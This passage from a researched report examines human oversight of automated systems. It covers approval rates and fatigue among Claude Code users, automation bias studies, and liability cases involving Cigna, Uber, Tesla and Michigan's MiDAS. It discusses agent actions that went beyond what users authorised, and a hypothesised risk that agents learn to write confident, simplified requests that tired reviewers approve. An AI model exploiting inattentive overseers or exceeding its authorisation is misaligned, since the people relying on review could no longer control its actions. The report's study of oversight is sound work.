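Coding agents provide the best evidence on approvals, because they ask for permission often and their developers can count the answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

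A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is more revealing. They evidently do object to some things, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

To find out how many dangerous requests people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

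If the clinic's reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, she would stop five of the day's 40, and at 5% she would stop two. Compared with these rates, the assumption that she catches a quarter is generous.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, almost no more than auto mode alone.

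Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual. But the command was clearly dangerous, and many real errors are harder to spot. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

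In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment suggests that few people review that carefully for long.

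### From approving to interrupting

Users can also choose to see fewer approval requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

This becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

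Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data do not show that these users are watching closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users therefore often interrupt to get the work done rather than to prevent harm.

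Human involvement also declines as tasks get harder. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude itself classified these actions, and Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed the work later.

### How developers supervise their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched their agents at work. They put more effort into setting limits, agreeing on a plan, splitting the job into small pieces and reviewing the finished code.

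Even that review relied on shortcuts. Several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time, but they miss departures from the plan and mistakes that the tests do not cover. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues needed to know exactly how the code worked to make decisions. Another complained that each correction meant reviewing everything again.

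Reviewing an agent's code is not enough, because the agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, therefore asked 203 developers about code and actions separately. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

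Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported reviewing six of the seven types of action less closely than other developers did.

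Developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to wave through four sensitive types of action, such as running destructive commands. All these findings are self-reported, and the sample is not representative. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had completed the survey implausibly fast.

Developers don't generally want agents to check in more often. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to vary how much a coding agent does alone, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

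### Approval fatigue and situation awareness

The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues connect this fatigue with another problem, the loss of situation awareness (perceiving and understanding what is going on around a decision). They draw on decades of research on automation rather than measurements of their own.

A well-rested reviewer can lack situation awareness too. Suppose the clinic's agent reads an email one morning and changes a supplier's bank details. That afternoon it submits a payment of €8,400 to that supplier for the reviewer's approval. The name, amount and invoice number are correct. Unless she knows about the email, she has no reason to refuse, and looking at the same screen for longer won't help her.

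To oversee an agent properly, a reviewer has to track its plan, its earlier actions and the information it has received, often while doing other work. The agent produces this material faster than a person can read it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as the machine does more, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. A pharmacist who has approved an agent's renewals for two years may have become worse at noticing dangerous drug combinations.

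If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent's next version, they may also teach it to write confident, simplified requests that tired reviewers accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people adapt to working with agents, but partly by no longer approving each action. People also learned how far to trust search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that judging a search result is much easier than authorising one step of a plan already under way.

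### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers can be just as hasty when they make decisions about people. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

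The process, called PxDx, was not an AI agent. According to the patients who later sued, it flagged treatments that did not match preset criteria, and doctors then rejected them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the files. If so, the average is misleadingly precise, because a doctor who rejects a batch of 1,000 claims in 20 minutes averages 1.2 seconds per claim but may not have considered any patient individually.

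Cigna disputes this account. In a court filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied violating federal benefits law in its decisions on their claims.

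The patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed their case. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, but Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that the patients could amend them. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had claims processed through PxDx. Cigna said that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent these three no such letter. The three suspected that Cigna often kept its use of PxDx secret, but they had no evidence.

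Judge Drozd let at least some of the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care was needed. Because Cigna had promised human review, patients had a reason to sue if the review was not genuine.

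The case is moving slowly. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and was facing a similar class action in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). At that time, the court had scheduled the California trial for the end of November 2027.

### Experiments on automation bias

More time would not solve everything, because reviewers are also prone to automation bias, or undue trust in machines. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of this bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. When a computer aid failed to point out certain events, students who had the aid responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it.

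Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead even experts, though experience helps. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

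*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites another experiment from 2023, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses, AI may still have improved their overall accuracy.

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to work through with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of AI training. One group received correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73%. The errors lowered scores despite the doctors' training, but the trial had no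 untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

### When reviewers improve decisions

Reviewers sometimes improve decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she is better than the system at the task, perhaps because she has information it lacks.

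In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to a child-welfare hotline by risk, and a fault caused it to display the wrong score for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff also had other information, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

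*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who took her time and found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake and prevented an almost certain denial. She says her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one doctor's account, and the errors were human, but it suggests that a skilled reviewer with access to the file can catch many errors if her employer gives her enough time.

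The clinic could give its reviewer similar conditions by sending her fewer cases. At three minutes each, she can check 120 actions in six hours, or 3% of the total. Suppose software picks out the 120 riskiest actions, and these include 24 of the day's 40 errors. If she catches three-quarters of those, she stops 18 errors instead of 10. Of the 22 that remain, she approves six, and the other 16 go out without human approval. These rates are invented too, and the result depends heavily on how well the software identifies risky actions.

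The reviewer also needs the patient's file, not just the agent's summary, and the authority to refuse without asking a manager. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not influence them. They also recommend ending productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval. Finally, someone has to tell the reviewer which of her decisions turned out badly, such as when a patient fell ill, so that she can learn from them.

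### How a regulator could test oversight

Most of these conditions leave traces that a regulator could inspect. The clinic's logs could show how long the reviewer spent on each action, whether she opened the patient's file and how often she refused. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not rise when decisions become more complicated. These are only warning signs, because a reviewer may become both faster and better with experience.

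A regulator can plant known errors among the actions a reviewer checks to test whether she could really override the AI system. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software has to ensure that approving a planted error does no harm. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, is too pessimistic in arguing that a regulator can see only procedure, such as whether an organisation appointed and trained a reviewer.

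The test has to resemble the reviewer's normal work. If she sees 50 extra errors in one day, more than twice the usual number, she may notice and become more careful. The regulator could instead plant two errors a day for 25 working days. If she catches 40 of the 50, her true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches only a quarter of errors.

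The regulator should also count the correct actions a reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the agent useless, and at an insurer she would deny treatment to patients who are entitled to it. Running the same errors through an automated check, as Anthropic did, would help show what the reviewer adds.

Planted errors have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to discipline them, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that such experiments need expertise that small businesses often lack, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments when the software or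 the staff change. Some errors are hard to plant because people disagree about what counts as one. It is fairly clear whether a prescription is dangerous, but it may not be clear whether a rejected job applicant was treated fairly.

Checklists avoid these drawbacks, but they work badly without definite standards. *How to Test for Compliance* points out that almost any arrangement could then pass, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. A regulator could reserve experiments for organisations whose checklists or logs look doubtful, such as a clinic that reports spending 5.4 seconds on each approval.

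## Who is blamed when a nominal reviewer is present

Suppose the clinic's reviewer, who has 5.4 seconds to check each action, approves the renewal that makes the patient ill. Her name is on the approval, so her managers may discipline her and a newspaper may name her. But the patient will probably sue the clinic, which is liable for its employees' carelessness. The reviewer can therefore take most of the blame even though the clinic pays most of the damages.

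### The pilots of Air France Flight 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) develops her idea from accidents with older kinds of automation, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The plane was flying from Brazil to France when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. Without a speed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly in a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up, although a pilot recovers from a stall by pointing it down. A second pilot tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

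The stall warning made things worse. Once the nose was far too high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right move, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators listed several causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback from the plane's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets put the pilots in their headlines. One CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

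Elish traces the blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The certification does not cover whether a pilot can take over after hours of watching screens, which decades of research suggest people do badly. If the handover fails, the software has still met its standard, so the blame falls on the pilot. An approval step for an AI agent can work the same way. If the developer assumes in its manual that a doctor checks every renewal, any bad renewal that gets through looks like the doctor's failure.

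Elish acknowledges, though, that the pilots had enough information to save the plane, so this is not quite a case of misplaced liability. A moral crumple zone can be a person who made a real mistake and was also blamed for other people's mistakes.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not expect every automated system to produce a scapegoat. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display suggested it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when the manufacturer's responsibility was already clear. In 1979, by contrast, poor instruments misled the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant during a partial meltdown, and a front-page headline blamed human error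 within two weeks. Timing probably matters for AI agents too. A reviewer is more likely to be judged fairly if investigators get the agent's logs before the company issues its first statement.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Elish describes what happens after an accident, while Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt flawed systems. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, and compared the tasks they require of human overseers with research on how well people perform them. Most of the research suggests that people cannot perform them reliably. If so, an agency that would not let unreliable software decide alone may buy it anyway, mistakenly assuming that an official will catch the errors.

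One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' freedom to disagree with the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this incoherent. If the scores may not change any sentences, judges have no reason to use them, and if they do change sentences, the court's worries remain.

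Green also argues that human oversight moves responsibility from the leaders who choose a system, and the vendors who sell it, to the staff who use it. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm for assessing job seekers, which it praised as objective and precise. When the public became concerned, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a human reviews. In this way, an agency can take credit for the software's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

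Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief called the investigation sloppy, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a tool into use.

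Green seems right about who deserved the blame. But the officers' presence did not protect the city from paying. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based solely on facial recognition. Williams had not sued the vendors, and they paid nothing.

Green goes further and claims that oversight rules would weaken leaders' accountability even if reviewers were reliable. This is less convincing, since reliable reviewers would leave much less harm to answer for. Green's remedy would help whether or not reviewers were reliable. It would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. The people who chose the system would then be on record as having decided to use it.

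### The safety driver in Tempe

Supervised vehicles are a harder test, because a human can usually prevent the crash by braking. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down until just before the impact. Tempe's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charging the driver.

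Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own safety features while its software was driving. According to Elish, those features would probably have stopped the car in time. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

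In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. Arizona suspended the company's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

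Vasquez therefore took all of the criminal blame, while Uber paid the family and lost its permission to test in the state. She had the power to intervene, since she had a brake pedal and her only job was to monitor the car. But Uber had her do alone a task that people are known to do badly. A prosecutor looking for one careless act will find the driver's glance at a phone more easily than a series of staffing and software decisions.

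### The verdict against Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, blaming the driver helped Tesla much less. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

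McGee was a very careless supervisor. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit, and he later testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in his three months of owning the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park and then continued with Autopilot on.

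Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the system. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software also worked on the country road where he crashed. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues for Tesla, lists three design defects that the plaintiffs alleged. They claimed that the car did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera-based system to check that the driver was paying attention, and did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. In effect, the first two complaints were that Tesla relied on a human supervisor without making sure that he could and did supervise.

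In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's side and $70 million for Angulo, the full awards that Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives. In Florida a defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault:

33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

McGee's share therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. (Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer in the same position would owe the victims the full amount.) But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee had already settled.

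Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury did not hold Tesla responsible. The Miami Herald counts three Autopilot trials in three years. *Benavides* was the only one in which jurors found Autopilot culpable, and the first with a victim from outside the car. Unlike a bystander, a driver who sues over his own crash has to explain his own carelessness. The clinic's patient is like the bystander because she had no part in the approval.

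One verdict is limited evidence, partly because the jury heard about more than the car's design. Tesla (2025) complained in its motion to overturn the verdict that the plaintiffs had distracted jurors with Elon Musk's predictions, dissimilar accidents and accusations about missing crash data. The accusations about data had some basis. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Judge Beth Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. She upheld the verdict in February 2026.

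Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Its basic position, as it told the trial judge, is that McGee "alone caused the crash" and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that manufacturers will leave out safety features if they can be held liable whenever a reckless driver misuses one. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive damages.

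Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. If the court accepts that McGee was the sole cause, the presence of a human supervisor will have protected Tesla from all liability.

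### Experiments with shared blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants how they would assign blame in hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

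A nominal reviewer is nearly always in the second situation, because her role comes into question only if the agent makes an error and she fails to stop it. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faulty automation. The *Benavides* jury put most of the fault on the human, but it was not lenient towards Tesla, which it ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors who see a company's internal evidence may judge it differently from people who read a short story about a crash.

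Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied professional reviewers in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 participants acted as jurors and read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient (brain bleed) | Sided with the patient (lung cancer) |
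|---|---|---|
| Found the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |

The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The radiologist got no clear protection when the AI system made the same mistake, and considerably more blame when it had been right. This gives a reviewer a selfish reason to approve. If the clinic's doctor wrongly overrules the agent, a log will show that the agent was right. If she approves its mistake, jurors may judge her about as harshly as if she had worked alone.

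*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether people blame judges differently for following or rejecting an algorithm's advice, and did not find this pattern. In two survey experiments with three American samples, the advice generally made no difference to how much blame the judge received. People may expect judges to make up their own minds, whereas a radiologist who ignored a correct warning looks careless.

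These experiments provide more evidence about blame for the reviewer than about blame for the organisation. The radiologist was the only defendant in Bernstein's stories, so the results cannot show whether the same jurors would have found the hospital liable. Researchers could test this by describing the same harm with and without a reviewer and asking jurors how much the organisation should pay.

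### Why organisations keep nominal reviewers

If a reviewer catches few errors, her employer may still have reasons to keep her. The reasons overlap, but they predict different behaviour.

| Reason for keeping the reviewer | Behaviour it predicts |
|---|---|
| Protection from liability | The company points to the reviewer when someone sues, and prefers reviewers whose mistakes it does not have to pay for |
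| Legal compliance | Review appears where a law requires it or exempts decisions that involve a human, and disappears when the law changes |
| Catching errors | The company measures what reviewers catch, gives them time, and replaces them if something else works better |
| Customer trust | The company advertises the review and keeps it where customers care about it |
| Transition to full automation | Review shrinks as the system's record improves |

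Protection from liability gives some companies a stronger reason than others to use a reviewer. In a civil case, an employee's carelessness counts as her employer's, so a reviewer on staff gives the company little protection. Hiring one may even help a patient who sues, because the patient can now point to a careless person. A company gains more if the reviewer works for somebody else. Tesla's supervisor was its customer, and the reviewer of a developer's medical software is usually a doctor at the clinic that uses it. The liability explanation is therefore more plausible for developers than for deployers, though an employee can still face criminal charges or bad publicity in the employer's place, as Vasquez did.

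Companies rarely explain in public why they want a human present. Tesla came close in a commercial, aired before McGee bought his car, which claimed that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found no evidence that McGee had seen it. "Legal reasons" could mean that Tesla wanted someone else to be liable, or that traffic law required a driver. The commercial also exaggerated what the car could do. Tesla staged parts of it, and one car crashed during filming, so there were safety reasons to have a human there too.

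Tesla's plans for automated lane changes are similarly ambiguous. Elish recounts that in 2015 the company proposed requiring drivers to approve each lane change by using the turn signal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the idea under a headline about who is responsible when a driverless car crashes. But Musk also said that year that the technology was not yet good enough for drivers to give up responsibility. The evidence is equally consistent with Tesla protecting itself and with Tesla needing drivers to catch errors until the software improved.

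Tesla's response to McGee's strikeouts reveals more than its advertising does. If Tesla depended on him to catch errors, it should have treated 23 recorded lapses in three months as an emergency, but it left Autopilot available to him. This counts against the idea that Tesla wanted a human there to catch errors, at least in McGee's case. It doesn't prove that Tesla wanted a scapegoat, since the company may just have been reluctant to annoy a customer.

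Tesla's decision to blame McGee in court shows how it used the driver's presence after the crash, but it is weak evidence of why the company required a driver beforehand. Almost any defendant would have made the same argument, whatever its original reasons for the requirement. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, which suggests that it expected the argument to succeed.

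Some companies have behaved as the error-catching explanation predicts. Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands people stopped, found that an automated check stopped far more, and made the check its default. According to Elish, Google stopped trying to build a car whose driver would take over in emergencies because it decided it could not make the handover work. Both decisions are also consistent with a transition to full automation.

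The evidence for the legal compliance explanation comes mainly from British employers. The data protection regulator found that some intended to stay outside the rules on automated decisions but struggled to do so efficiently. The customer trust explanation has less support, though the Austrian employment service spoke of a "second opinion" in response to public concern, which is close to what that explanation predicts.

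The opinion column *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that laid off senior staff and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. It does not establish how common the practice is. If it is common, the more likely explanation is that companies want reviewers who can catch errors, not just people to blame, because a company that only wanted a signature could hire someone cheaper.

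Internal documents would be much better evidence than any of this, particularly if they showed what a company did after learning that its reviewers caught almost nothing. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the lawsuit about its 1.2-second reviews, and these may include such documents.

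## What happened when organisations removed human checks

Courts, auditors and a Royal Commission have already obtained documents of this kind about two governments that removed staff from decisions about individuals. The programmes, in Michigan and Australia, applied simple, fixed rules rather than using AI agents. But both have been through a decade of lawsuits and inquiries, longer than any company has been running AI agents.

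### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in financial trouble after the 2008 recession. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency launched a computer system called MiDAS. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud, and then collected the money.

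A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (on FindLaw). When the system suspected someone, it sent them a questionnaire. It recorded fraud if the person chose certain multiple-choice answers or did not reply. A notice then gave the person 30 days to protest, after which the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency sometimes took money from people who had protested on time. In December 2014 it told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested through the agency's website, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency reviewed what he had submitted only afterwards. It concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money.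 The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and has since left them to trained staff. It then rechecked 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

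| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed 43,928 findings, about 70%, according to SBAM, a small-business association. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the often-quoted error rate of 93% came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

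The gap between 85% and 44% is poor evidence of how much human review helped. The agency did not refer cases at random, and those it referred may have been stronger to begin with. It is also unclear how much the investigators did, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says only that these cases "had some level of staff involvement". Even with that involvement, 44% of the findings were wrong.

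In most of the reversed cases, people had received more than they were entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS was therefore especially bad at identifying intent, as would be expected if it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

Other errors came from bad data. The agency sometimes attributed wages from an employer's quarterly report to weeks when the person had not earned them. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes records that suggest a fault in importing data, which often led to accusations based on incomplete information. An investigator might have caught either problem by telephoning the employer, but not by relying on the data already in the system.

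### Nine years to a settlement

Carr writes that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the findings when claimants challenged them. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a human double-check the computer's conclusions. It was obvious who was responsible, but suing the state proved difficult.

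Bauserman and two other claimants sued in 2015, and the courts spent the first few years deciding whether they had sued in time. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit began when a person first lost property. One of the three lead plaintiffs had missed it, and the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) notes that the ruling reduced the number of people who could be paid. The state also argued that the plaintiffs already had other remedies and could not claim damages under the state constitution, but it lost by four votes to three in July 2022.

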